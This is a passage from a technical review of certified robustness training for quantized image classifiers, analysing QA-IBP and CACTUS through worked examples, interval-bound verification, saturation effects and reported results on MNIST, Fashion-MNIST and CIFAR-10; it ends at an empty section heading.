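They evaluated all the networks with the merged bound, so the differences come from training alone. Merging during training helped the small network by almost four percentage points under softplus, but hardly helped the large one. Cross-entropy helped at every size, by about two points on the medium and large networks. Lechner and colleagues report no comparison of losses for integer networks, so it is unclear whether the hinge loss lowered their certified accuracy.

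### Gradients through simulated rounding

QA-IBP applies the simulated rounding of quantization-aware training in two places. It rounds the weights and biases to their fixed-point grids before the network multiplies them by the midpoints and radii. After rescaling, it rounds both ends of each neuron's interval.

Lechner and colleagues quantize every layer to 8 bits in formats they choose in advance. In their MNIST network, activations are multiples of 1/32, weights are multiples of 1/64 and biases are multiples of 1/8. A weight times an activation is thus a multiple of 1/2048, and multiplying the integer sum of these products by 1/64 (a shift right by six places) converts it back to multiples of 1/32. An 8-bit activation in this format can reach 255/32, or just under 8. For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, they use multiples of 1/16, which doubles both the range and the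 step size.

The straight-through estimator passes the gradient back through each rounding. In the example at radius 20, raising the bias by 1 leaves the loss at 3, because 91/4 still rounds down to 22. Raising it by 2 gives 92/4 = 23 and cuts the loss to 2. The true derivative is zero, but the straight-through estimate is −1/4 per unit of bias, which is the average slope of the step function.

The estimate for each of the two weights is −80/4 = −20, because the lower bound comes from the corner of the box where both pixels are 80. The clean image would give −100/4 = −25 for the positive weight and −60/4 = −15 for the negative one. The difference of 5 pushes both weights towards zero, because the radius of a first-layer neuron's sum is ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. Training on the bounds therefore penalizes large weights, and the penalty grows with ε.

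Huang and colleagues use the estimator to attack quantized networks rather than to train them, and they program it compactly. They replace Round(x) with Round(x) + x − x′, where x′ is a copy of x that the software treats as a constant. In the forward pass, x and x′ cancel. In the backward pass, only x contributes a derivative, which is 1. Deleting the rounding would also make the derivative 1, but later layers would then compute their gradients from the wrong activations, and the errors would accumulate.

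*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) gives some theoretical support for the estimator. It studies a network with two linear layers, binary activations, and normally distributed inputs. With a suitable estimator, the expected surrogate gradient correlates positively with the true gradient of the average loss, and following it leads to a critical point. A poor choice of estimator makes training unstable near some minima, which experiments on CIFAR-10 confirmed. The theorem covers ordinary outputs, not interval bounds, so the estimator is still a heuristic for QA-IBP. A bad gradient can produce a network that is hard to certify, but it cannot invalidate a certificate, because the certificate depends only on the forward pass.

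As in ordinary quantization-aware training, no gradient passes back through a saturated value. In QA-IBP, an upper bound can saturate even when the clean activation is well inside the range, and this later proved a serious obstacle to training.

### Pre-training and the rising radius

Training starts with 5,000 ordinary steps without intervals, at a learning rate of 0.0005. Lechner and colleagues then switch to training on the bounds, lower the learning rate to 0.0001 and raise the radius linearly from 0 to 4 pixel levels. They also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

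"Certified Training for Quantized Neural Networks" reports 5,000,000 steps in total, with 512 images each, on a single GPU. On MNIST's 60,000 training images, that would be about 42,700 passes through the data, whereas Gowal and colleagues used 100 passes for MNIST in full precision. Only the first thousandth of the steps are pre-training, but they let training on the bounds start with weights that already separate the classes.

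As the radius grows from 0 to 4, it takes fractional values. Because pixels are whole numbers, a fractional radius allows no more images than the whole number below it, but it lets the intervals widen gradually before rounding. After rounding, they widen in jumps. In the example, a radius of 0.3 puts the sum between 188.5 and 191.5, and both ends give h = 47. At 0.4, the sum lies between 188 and 192, and h lies between 47 and 48. Rounding can make an interval narrower or wider than its real-valued counterpart, by less than one step.

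In full-precision experiments, training depended heavily on the schedule. Gowal and colleagues could not train any network on MNIST at radius 0.4 without the gradual increase. The best reached 11.35% accuracy, the same as labeling every digit a one. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that plain IBP also failed to converge at this radius when the increase was 2.5 times faster. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, even with the original schedule, the error on clean images fell quickly, but for more than 100 passes no test image had a certificate.

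A radius of 0.4 is 102 pixel levels, about 25 times the largest radius in the QA-IBP experiments. At 4 levels, the intervals start much narrower, so an integer network may tolerate a faster increase, but Lechner and colleagues do not test other schedules.

### Why QA-IBP uses intervals instead of linear bounds

Interval bounds ignore how neurons depend on each other, and merging corrects this only in the last layer. Linear relaxation preserves these dependencies throughout the network by bounding each neuron from above and below with linear functions of the input pixels. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the usual construction for ReLU. If a neuron's interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear there and the bounds are exact. If the interval runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u),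 and the lower bound is any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

This relaxation's error shrinks with the interval, so the relaxation is almost exact when the radius is small. At zero, the upper line is 0.5 too high for inputs between −1 and 1, but only 0.05 too high for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1.

Rounding behaves differently. Rounding down gives a result between z − 1 and z, so the natural linear bounds are two parallel lines one step apart. If the interval contains a jump, any pair of linear bounds must be a full step apart at that jump, however narrow the interval is. The neuron h in the example has ten such jumps between 42 and 52, whereas a ReLU has a single bend.

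This slack also grows from layer to layer. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each with up to one step of slack, and weights with an average magnitude of 0.05, the slack can reach 50 steps. Interval bounds don't need this slack because they round their two ends exactly. They can be tighter for neurons whose intervals are only about a step wide, which is what training aims for.

When the intervals are wide, linear bounds can still be much tighter. If two neurons both compute h, intervals allow their difference to be anything from −10 to 10, while the linear bands keep it between −1 and 1. Linear bounds settled many small-radius cases in Huang and colleagues' verifier. These bounds used a band of half a step on each side of the rounding and a clamp built from two ReLUs. Lechner and colleagues argue that linear relaxations are less suited to piecewise-constant functions, but they do not test the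 claim, and for int8 it is probably true only of narrow intervals.

Tighter relaxations of a staircase exist, but they take a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022) derive the tightest convex description of a single neuron with a staircase activation, but the number of inequalities it requires can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The same is true of ReLU, so the steps alone don't cause this growth. They start with a few inequalities and add others only when the current solution violates them, using a fast method to find the next one. This helps a verifier that works on one image at a time, but training would have to repeat the whole optimization for every image in every step, or about 2.6 billion times in the QA-IBP experiments.

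## What QA-IBP achieved and where it failed

After training, one pass of interval bounds gives an answer for most images. For the others, Lechner and colleagues add a search that splits the set of allowed images into smaller pieces, which makes the verifier complete in theory. The combined method certified 95.6% of MNIST test images at a radius of 4 pixel levels, but nearly all of that came from the training rather than the search. On CIFAR-10, the training itself failed.

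### Splitting boxes of images

The verifier works through a list of boxes. A box gives every pixel a lowest and a highest value, and the first box on the list contains every allowed image. Each box goes through up to three steps:

1. The verifier propagates the box through the network. If the bounds certify the predicted class, the box contains no attack, and the verifier discards it.
2. Otherwise it runs PGD inside the box, with the network's rounding included. If PGD finds an attack, the verifier reports the image as vulnerable and stops.
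3. Otherwise it cuts the box in two at the pixel with the widest interval and puts both halves on the list.

If the list runs out, the image is robust.

The two-pixel network used earlier shows how a cut can help. Its pixels are 100 and 60, and its neuron h gives class A the score 2h + 5 and class B the score h + 30. At radius 6, h lies between 40 and 55, so A's lower bound and B's upper bound are both 85, and the separate bounds can't prove the image robust. Cutting the first pixel's range of 94 to 106 gives the halves 94 to 100 and 101 to 106. In the lower half, h is at most 50, so B's upper bound falls to 80. In the upper half, h is at least 45, so A's lower bound rises to 95. A's lower bound is now above B's upper bound in both halves, which proves the image robust.

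The search must end because the inputs are whole numbers. Each split divides a box of n images into two boxes of a and b images, where a + b = n, so a² + b² is less than n². The sum of the squared sizes of all boxes on the list therefore falls at every step. Because this sum is a whole number and cannot go below zero, it cannot fall forever.

This proof does not account for ties. At radius 18, the pixel values 82 and 78 give both classes of the example network a score of 55. The network's tie rule predicts A, so this image is not an attack. But the certificate requires a strict inequality, so step 1 fails even on a box that holds only this image. PGD then finds no attack, and the box cannot be cut further. Running the network on any one-image box and applying its tie rule fixes the problem.

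Lechner and colleagues contrast their complete verifier with IBP verifiers for real-valued networks, which are incomplete. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because those verifiers are called incomplete based on a single pass of bounds. Splitting the input box into smaller boxes brings the interval bounds closer to the true range of outputs, so it would settle real-valued networks too, except when the smallest margin in the box is exactly zero.

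For MNIST, the guarantee that the search ends has little practical value. Testing every image in the first box one at a time would give the same guarantee, but the box holds far too many images to test. At radius 1, a pixel can take three values, so the box holds 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. At radius 4, it holds about 10⁷⁴⁸. Excluding impossible values below 0 shrinks the box, but even an all-black image has 2⁷⁸⁴ allowed versions at radius 1, or about 10²³⁶.

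Splitting also makes little progress in a realistic time. If a GPU could process a million boxes per second, with a limit of 20 seconds per image, there would be time to cut each of 23 pixels once, in every combination. Each cut roughly halves one pixel's interval, so the total width of the 784 intervals falls by less than 2%, and the bounds on the scores usually tighten by a similarly small amount.

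### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Lechner and colleagues trained one network per dataset for 5 million steps, with 8-bit weights and activations. They then ran the verifier on every test image, with a limit of 20 seconds per image. The MNIST network has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Its convolutional layers alone contain about 3 million weights, whereas the network that Henzinger and colleagues verified had 52,650 parameters in total and used 6 bits.

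The table gives the accuracies that Lechner and colleagues report for their method and for the two bit-vector methods that preceded it:

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, radius 1 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bit-vector method | 97.1% | 92% | 0% | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
| Improved bit-vector method | 97.1% | 99% | 53% | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
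| QA-IBP | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The earlier networks were smaller, used fewer bits and had no robustness training. Their results also come from small subsets of the test images, which is how a certified figure of 99% can exceed a clean accuracy of 97.1%. At radius 4, Henzinger and colleagues solved 54 of the 97 MNIST images they checked and 18 of the 44 from Fashion-MNIST. The 53% and 36% seem to be these counts divided by the 100 and 50 images originally selected, although the first would then be 54%. The "solved" images may also include some for which the solver found an attack, so the true certified accuracy could be lower.

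None of this closes the gap between 36% and 59.8%. With 50 images, chance could move the 36% by about 13 points either way, which still leaves it well below 59.8%. The comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from training, because Lechner and colleagues did not run their verifier on an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

They did test how much the splitting contributes, by comparing the full verifier with a version that checks the first box's bounds, tries PGD once and gives up. The table shows the share of images left undecided. (Their caption describes these as the images decided, but their text and the note "lower is better" show that it is the reverse.)

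| Verifier | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 1 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds and PGD only | 0.35% | 3.51% | 3.96% | 19.23% |
| With splitting | 0.35% | 3.47% | 3.93% | 18.51% |

Each test set has 10,000 images. On MNIST at radius 4, splitting settled 4 more of them, and on Fashion-MNIST it settled 72 out of 1,923, so almost all the certificates come from the first pass of bounds. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reports that on ordinarily trained networks, incomplete methods such as interval bounds can verify only a small percentage of the images that resist attack. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from training.

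The undecided images also leave the networks' true robust accuracy uncertain. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 4, it could be anywhere from 59.8% to about 78.3%, where the upper figure assumes that every undecided image is robust and correctly classified. On MNIST, the range is only 95.6% to 99.1%.

Verification became much faster. The undecided MNIST images at radius 4 took about two hours of computing in total, whereas the improved bit-vector method averaged 90 seconds on each image it solved, even though its network was far smaller. But the radius is modest, since full-precision IBP reaches a similar certified accuracy on MNIST at a far larger radius (0.3 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale).

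### CIFAR-10: accurate or certified, but not both

For CIFAR-10, Lechner and colleagues reused the Fashion-MNIST design and tried three strengths of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. With the strongest decay, the network keeps three-quarters of its clean accuracy at radius 4, but its clean accuracy is low. With the weakest decay, it classifies reasonably well but has no certificates even at radius 1. Lechner and colleagues also tried larger models on all three datasets, with results like those in the last row. The problem therefore extends beyond colour photographs, since larger networks also had it on MNIST.

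Lechner and colleagues say the table shows the known trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The first two rows fit that explanation, since halving the decay raises clean accuracy by 9.6 points and lowers certified accuracy at radius 4 by 1.8 points. The last row looks more like a failure of training, because a trade-off alone would not normally reduce certified accuracy to zero at a change of one pixel level.

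In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) report a best-effort reproduction of QA-IBP with a different network and verifier. It reached 64.47% clean and 56.90% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2 pixel levels, so 8-bit arithmetic alone cannot explain the original result.

### How clamping removes the gradient

Lechner and colleagues trace the failure to saturation, which blocks the gradient. In many neurons, both bounds reach the ends of the integer range.

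The neuron h in the example has a clean value of 47. Suppose its output has 6 bits, so that it can range from 0 to 63. At a radius of 48, its sum lies between −50 and 430. Dividing by 4 and rounding down gives bounds of −13 and 107, and both fall outside the range:

| | Lower bound | Clean value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| After rescaling and rounding | −13 | 47 | 107 |
| After clamping to 0–63 | 0 | 47 | 63 |
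| Derivative of the clamp | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Derivative of a plain ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary quantization-aware training would use the middle column, where the derivative is 1. QA-IBP trains on the outer columns, where both derivatives are zero, so a small change to the neuron's weights has no effect on the loss. Only quantized networks saturate at both ends, because they cap activations. In a full-precision network, ReLU would cut off only the lower bound, and the upper bound would stay at 107 and could still carry a gradient.

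A radius of 48 is far larger than any in the experiments, but intervals widen from layer to layer, so a neuron deep in the network can have bounds like these at radius 4. If a whole layer saturates, the layers before it receive no gradient. The layers after it still receive a gradient, but their input box is the full range for every image, so training can only shrink their weights or shift their biases. Shi and colleagues derived a growth factor for intervals that increases with the number of inputs per neuron, which would explain why larger models failed more readily.

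This also suggests why weight decay mattered so much. Decay shrinks weights even when they have no gradient. In the example, shrinking both weights by a little over 40% brings the upper bound back inside the range, and the gradient returns. But decay also shrinks the weights used to distinguish classes, which is consistent with the low clean accuracy in the first two rows. The loss has no term for clean images, so the network with 83.1% accuracy presumably learned to classify during pre-training and the early steps, while the radius was close to zero.

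Saturation is a plausible explanation, but there is little published evidence for it. Lechner and colleagues do not report what share of neurons saturated or whether a wider range fixed the problem. Full-precision IBP can also fail to train on CIFAR-10, even with no upper limit on activations, so saturation may not be the only cause.

The clamp helps verification by putting a hard limit on how loose any neuron's bounds can become, which is partly why Henzinger and colleagues chose interval bounds.

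### Remedies for saturation

Lechner and colleagues mainly propose choosing each layer's range from its bounds instead of its clean activations. In the example, halving the multiplier from 1/4 to 1/8 gives an upper bound of 53, which fits under 63 and has a gradient again. But each integer step then covers twice as much, so the clean value becomes 23, which represents 46 on the old scale instead of 47. Since the bounds widen as the radius rises, the rounding would get coarser throughout training.

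Such a range can change during training, but it has to stay fixed afterwards. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) distinguishes static quantization, which sets the range before the network runs, from dynamic quantization, which calculates it for each set of activations at run time. With dynamic quantization, an attacker who changes the image could also change the multiplier. The QA-IBP bounds assume one fixed multiplier, so they would no longer be sound.

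Another option is to learn the range, as PACT does in ordinary quantization-aware training. PACT treats the largest representable activation as a parameter and adjusts it by gradient descent. With the QA-IBP loss, this would probably make saturation worse. Lowering the maximum of a saturated neuron narrows its interval, and a narrower interval can never raise the loss, so training would tend to lower the maximum further. *RobustMQ* (2023) also warns that PACT can cause vanishing gradients in ordinary training. Setting the range from a moving average of the bounds, similar to the one Jacob and colleagues keep of the activations, would avoid the tendency to lower the maximum because the average does not depend on the loss.

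Using more bits would reduce saturation without making the rounding coarser. With a 7-bit output, h could reach 127, so its upper bound of 107 would fit. Lechner and colleagues suggest using different precisions in different layers, which would limit the extra memory and computation to the layers that saturate.

They also propose changing the weight decay over time, for example keeping it strong while bounds are saturated and relaxing it later. This is the easiest remedy to test. They tried three weight decay values but none between 0.00001 and 0.00005, the range over which certified accuracy at radius 1 rises from zero to 34.1%. Current work on full-precision networks searches training settings more widely. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, tune IBP-based training with multi-objective optimisation, which looks for the best compromises between competing goals.

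A final option is to narrow the intervals by propagating a smaller box, as some full-precision methods do. Lechner and colleagues mention these methods as a promising direction. A box of radius 10 around the example image bounds h between 35 and 60, well inside the range. The box would still have to avoid regions where the neuron is already saturated.

Zonotopes, shapes that represent how neurons depend on shared inputs, can also give narrower bounds because they can rule out combinations of neuron values that intervals allow. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) derives the best zonotope for rounding to the nearest integer. If an interval contains a point where the rounded value jumps, the best zonotope keeps the unrounded value and adds an error of at most 1/2. Zonotopes could reduce saturation in deep layers, but the added error brings back the rounding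 slack that plain intervals avoid.

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried bound-based ranges or weight-decay schedules on integer bounds. Later methods instead train against worst-case changes to the weights (Xu and Singh) or bound how far any quantized version can differ from the original network (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025, *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks*).

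### Do robust integer networks always exist?

Lechner and colleagues also prove that robust quantized networks exist for simple data, where each input is a single integer and any two data points are at least 2ε apart. For any such dataset, some quantized network gives the correct label to every integer less than ε away from a data point. The number of neurons it needs grows in proportion to the number of integers covered.

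The proof builds a lookup table. For every integer x near a data point, the network has a group of five neurons that should output 1 if the input z equals x and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the label and adding up all the groups gives the right answer. The published formula for one group is

ReLU(z − x + 1) − ReLU(z − x) + ReLU(x − z) − ReLU(x − z − 1) − 1

This is zero for every integer z. The first two terms together give 1 when z is at least x, and the next two give 1 when z is below x, so exactly one pair equals 1 and the final −1 cancels it. Adding 1 inside the last two ReLUs repairs the formula:

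ReLU(z − x + 1) − ReLU(z − x) + ReLU(x − z + 1) − ReLU(x − z) − 1

Now both pairs equal 1 at z = x, and only one pair does elsewhere. The theorem still holds, but it has little bearing on image classifiers because the same construction for one MNIST image at radius 4 would need a group for each of about 10⁷⁴⁸ images.

A network built this way is robust, but a single pass of interval bounds may not prove it. If z can be x − 1, x or x + 1, the output of the repaired group is either 0 or 1. Interval bounds treat the four ReLUs as independent and give a range of −3 to 3. The splitting search would prove robustness quickly here because there is only one input to split.

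Lechner and colleagues then claim that the theorem fails for real-valued networks. They cite Mirman and colleagues for a dataset of three points, −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, 1 and −1, and state that no network with continuous activations can classify it robustly at radius 1. A simple network does so:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|

This function is positive between −1 and 1, and negative between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3. It is zero at −1 and 1, but these two points are outside all three neighbourhoods because Lechner and colleagues define robustness by changes strictly smaller than the radius. If the neighbourhoods included them, −1 would need both labels, and no classifier could succeed.

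The cited impossibility result applies only to interval proofs. Mirman and colleagues show that no ReLU network can be certified by interval bounds on this dataset at every radius below 1. They also prove that a robust real-valued network with a single hidden layer always exists for one-dimensional data. For example, the function 1 − |x| has a minimum of 0.4 for inputs between −0.6 and 0.6, but interval bounds allow ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) to both reach 0.6 at once, which gives a lower bound of −0.2 and no certificate. The proof for other networks relies on continuity. The score has to pass through zero at −1 and 1, and the interval bounds already include zero on some box strictly between those points.

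There is a genuine contrast with integer networks, but it lies in what intervals can prove. Measure the inputs in steps of 1/4, so that the three points become −8, 0 and 8 and a change smaller than 1 is at most three steps. Two neurons with one-bit outputs are enough:

p = max(0, min(1, x + 4)),  q = max(0, min(1, x − 4)),  score = 2p − 2q − 1

On the box from −3 to 3, x + 4 is at least 1 and x − 4 is at most −1, so interval bounds give exactly p = 1, q = 0 and a score of 1. On the boxes around −8 and 8, they give a score of exactly −1. All three points have certificates at every radius below 1. These certificates exist because the score jumps from −1 to 1 without being zero at any allowed input, and because saturation, which also stops gradients during training, makes the bounds exact.

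*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result for floating-point arithmetic. For any target function rounded to floating-point values, some network has interval bounds that match the function's exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. Over the real numbers, networks can only come arbitrarily close, and only for continuous functions. So any robust floating-point classifier on those inputs has an equivalent network that interval bounds can certify. If the same holds for 8-bit integers, such a network would exist for CIFAR-10, and the obstacle is finding it by training.

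## CACTUS: training against worst-case weight changes

QA-IBP builds one integer format into training. CACTUS, which Xu and Singh proposed in June 2025, instead searches for the small weight change that does the most damage and trains the network to withstand it, without rounding weights during training. A network that withstands the worst small change should also withstand rounding to int8 or to 16-bit floating point (fp16). In their experiments, CACTUS certified more images at int8 than QA-IBP did, but the theory explains little of that result, and some of the comparison figures are hard to believe.

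### Averaging over compressed copies

CACTUS is a general recipe for compression. At each training step it makes compressed copies of the current network and computes two losses for each copy, one on the clean image and one from certified training. With C as the set of copies, including the uncompressed network, the total is

L = (1 / |C|) · Σ over c in C of [λ · ℓ_clean(c) + (1 − λ) · ℓ_cert(c)]

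For pruning, which sets some weights to zero, the copies are real pruned networks. The weights that remain are the original ones, so gradients pass straight back to them. Rounding blocks the gradient, and here CACTUS uses a stand-in. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, had improved ordinary adversarial training by attacking the weights as well as the images. Xu and Singh apply the same attack to certified training. In place of a rounded copy they use a network with weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the change that maximizes

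ℓ_clean(θ + Δ) + ℓ_cert(θ + Δ), with |Δᵢ| ≤ η for every weight i

Gradient ascent looks for Δ. Training then adjusts θ to lower the loss at θ + Δ.

The paper is unclear about which of the two losses the weight λ multiplies. In the formula, λ multiplies the clean loss. But the training recipe starts with the clean loss alone and then raises λ from 0 to 0.75, which makes sense only if λ multiplies the certified loss. The whole warm-up lasts 500 batches, about a third of one pass through CIFAR-10.

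### Small boxes around an attack

The certified loss comes from SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), a full-precision method by Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*. Where plain IBP propagates the whole box of allowed images, SABR propagates a small part of it, chosen to contain a bad image:

1. Run a short PGD attack within radius ε and keep the point it reaches.
2. Pick a smaller radius τ, between 0.1 and 0.7 times ε in the experiments, and shift the point inward until the box of radius τ around it fits inside the original box.
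3. Propagate the small box with IBP and compute cross-entropy on the resulting bounds.

The two-pixel network from the earlier sections shows the gain. At radius 20, the worst image has both pixels at 80, where h is 22 and the true margin is −3. The full box lets h range from 22 to 72, and the separate score bounds give a margin bound of −53. Training on this bound would change the weights much more than the true margin justifies. With τ = 4, SABR's box covers 80 to 88 for the first pixel and 72 to 80 for the second, so h lies between 22 and 32 and the margin bound is −13.

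The benefit compounds in a deep network because interval widths grow more than proportionally with the size of the starting box. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for plain IBP. Mao and colleagues likewise conclude from their benchmark that reducing regularization cleverly is crucial, especially at large radii.

With the smaller box, the loss is no longer sound, because if PGD ends in the wrong corner, the box can miss an attack elsewhere. When Müller and colleagues placed the box at random instead of using PGD, certified accuracy on the first 1,000 test images fell from 61.0% to 28.3%. Interval bounds also fail to prove much of the robustness of SABR networks, so certifying them takes a stronger verifier. Xu and Singh run αβ-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting into cases, on the finished network.

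### What the theorem covers

Xu and Singh prove that the loss at the worst Δ is at least as large as the loss of the rounded network. The proof is short. Rounding to a grid with step q moves each weight by at most q/2. If q/2 is no more than η, the rounded network is one of the candidates for θ + Δ, and a maximum is never below the value of any candidate. (The main text asks for q ≤ η, which is stricter than the appendix's q ≤ 2η.)

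Cross-entropy computed on margin bounds can fall below ln 2, about 0.69, only if every bound is positive. If the maximum were exact and the certified loss sound, a total loss below ln 2 would therefore certify the training image for every set of weights within η, including the rounded weights.

CACTUS has neither. Gradient ascent finds a bad weight change, but not necessarily the worst, so the resulting loss may be lower than the loss after rounding. Wu and colleagues found that one ascent step gave almost the same robustness as five or ten, which makes one step a sensible choice for training but doesn't show that it gets near the maximum. SABR can also miss attacks, so even an exact maximum would bound only the rounded network's SABR loss, not its worst-case loss over all allowed images.

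The theorem also assumes that rounding affects only the weights and that no weight saturates. It therefore doesn't cover rounded activations, which caused much of the difficulty in integer networks. It still gives a reason to expect that flat regions of the loss, where small weight changes have little effect, are good starting points for quantization.

### A weight budget of 0.25

Xu and Singh set the weight-change budget η to 0.25. Int8 weights between −0.5 and 0.5 have a step of 1/255, so rounding changes each weight by at most 0.002, about 1/125 of the budget.

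The neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.3 and inputs 2.0 and 1.35 outputs 0.645. Errors of 0.002 in both weights can change the output by at most 0.007, but changes of 0.25 can lower it by 0.84, enough to reduce it to zero. Typical weights are much smaller than the ones in this example. In a SABR network, the average weight size is between 0.0006 and 0.07, depending on the layer, calculated by dividing the row sums that Müller and colleagues report by the number of inputs per neuron (with batch normalization merged in). A true worst-case change of 0.25 could reverse the sign of nearly every weight, and no network could classify anything afterwards. Yet the CACTUS network trained to 51.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

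So either the search for Δ falls far short of the worst case, or η is not in the units that the formula suggests. There are a few ways to read it:

| What η = 0.25 might limit | Size of the change | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight separately, as in the formula | Up to 0.25 per weight | Far beyond int8 rounding, and larger than most weights |
| Each layer's change relative to its weights, as in Wu and colleagues | A quarter of the layer's own size | 50 times the top of the range that worked best for them, 0.001 to 0.005 |
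| The Euclidean length of the whole change, as in the background section of Xu and Singh | About 0.00006 per weight if spread evenly over 17 million weights | Too small to cover int8 rounding, so the theorem would not apply |

Wu and colleagues argue against using the same fixed limit on weight changes for every layer. Weights differ in size from layer to layer, and multiplying one ReLU layer by 10 while dividing the next by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. A sensible limit for int8 would scale with each layer's weights, since the rounding error does too.

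The budget experiment makes the literal reading even less likely. Xu and Singh trained with four values of η on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the table gives clean and then certified accuracy in percent:

| Format | η = 0.1 | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 53.47 / 36.27 | 51.27 / 32.65 | 50.87 / 28.50 | 21.25 / 15.42 |
| fp16 | 45.17 / 28.45 | 48.16 / 31.89 | 48.24 / 28.14 | 20.45 / 16.72 |
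| int8 | 42.36 / 16.72 | 49.38 / 28.81 | 46.29 / 27.86 | 19.66 / 15.89 |

The network trained with a budget of 0.1 lost more than half its certified accuracy in int8 and almost 8 points in fp16, even though that budget is 50 times the int8 error computed above. Weight rounding alone would exceed 0.1 only if the weights reached about ±25 in int8, or more than 256 in fp16. It seems that either something other than weight rounding caused these losses or the budget is defined differently than assumed here.

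The overall trend is still believable. More protection against weight changes lowers accuracy before quantization but, up to a point, preserves more of it afterwards. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a related pattern in training without certificates. Small weight changes during training improved robustness somewhat, and large ones reduced it because resisting them used up some of the network's capacity.

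### Results in fp16 and int8

The main experiments use CNN7, a network with five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Each cell gives clean and then certified accuracy in percent:

| Network | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, unquantized | 99.23 / 98.22 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 79.21 / 62.83 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| SABR, fp16 | 96.14 / 81.12 | 96.24 / 74.28 | 67.18 / 31.25 | 45.35 / 12.11 |
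| SABR, int8 | 93.45 / 56.14 | 88.25 / 15.23 | 68.28 / 17.86 | 42.18 / 1.12 |
| QA-IBP, unquantized | 99.02 / 98.34 | 97.25 / 92.13 | 71.25 / 58.26 | 36.78 / 22.53 |
| QA-IBP, int8 | 99.12 / 95.21 | 95.67 / 91.24 | 64.47 / 56.90 | 32.57 / 20.75 |
| CACTUS, unquantized | 99.15 / 98.16 | 98.14 / 92.89 | 75.78 / 60.73 | 51.27 / 32.65 |
| CACTUS, fp16 | 98.89 / 97.33 | 97.98 / 92.55 | 74.65 / 58.27 | 48.16 / 31.89 |
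| CACTUS, int8 | 98.45 / 95.62 | 96.07 / 92.01 | 71.24 / 58.33 | 49.38 / 28.81 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, int8 certified accuracy was 17.86% for SABR, 56.90% for QA-IBP and 58.33% for CACTUS. At 8/255, it was 1.12%, 20.75% and 28.81%, respectively. Taken at face value, these results show that a network with leading certified accuracy at full precision can lose nearly all of it in ordinary conversion to int8, and that either form of quantization-aware certified training prevents this.

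The case for CACTUS over QA-IBP is weaker. In three of the four settings, it leads by less than 1.5 points of certified accuracy. Xu and Singh report standard deviations only for their pruning experiments, where certified accuracy varied by about 1 point between runs, so those three gaps could be noise. The 8-point gap at 8/255 is probably too large to be noise. CACTUS also has much higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 7 points at the smaller radius and 17 at the larger.

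Some or all of that advantage may come from SABR instead of the weight attack. QA-IBP propagates the full box, and plain SABR beats it by 12.6 certified points at 8/255 before quantization. QA-IBP then loses only 1.8 points at int8, while CACTUS loses 3.8. The missing experiment is QA-IBP with SABR's small boxes, which would keep the certified loss the same so that only the handling of rounding differed.

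A CACTUS network trained only on pruned copies kept 21.64% certified accuracy in int8 at 8/255, though nothing in its training imitated rounding. This also suggests that much of the protection may come from making the network less sensitive in general. Training on pruning and weight changes together gave 27.51% certified accuracy.

The QA-IBP results are surprising. CNN7 has about 17 million weights, yet the reproduction certified 56.90% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of two pixel levels, while Lechner and colleagues certified at most 34.1% at one. On MNIST, it certified 91.24% at a radius 19 times the largest in the original experiments. A stronger verifier can't explain the whole CIFAR-10 gap, because it doesn't affect clean accuracy, and the reproduction's clean accuracy was also far higher than that of the original network that reached 34.1%. CNN7's batch normalization may have helped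 by keeping activations in range. Xu and Singh say they used the original settings, but they also say all their networks trained for 100 passes through the data, whereas the original schedule would take about 51,000 on CIFAR-10. It seems best to treat their QA-IBP as a new implementation of the idea.

### Were the activations quantized?

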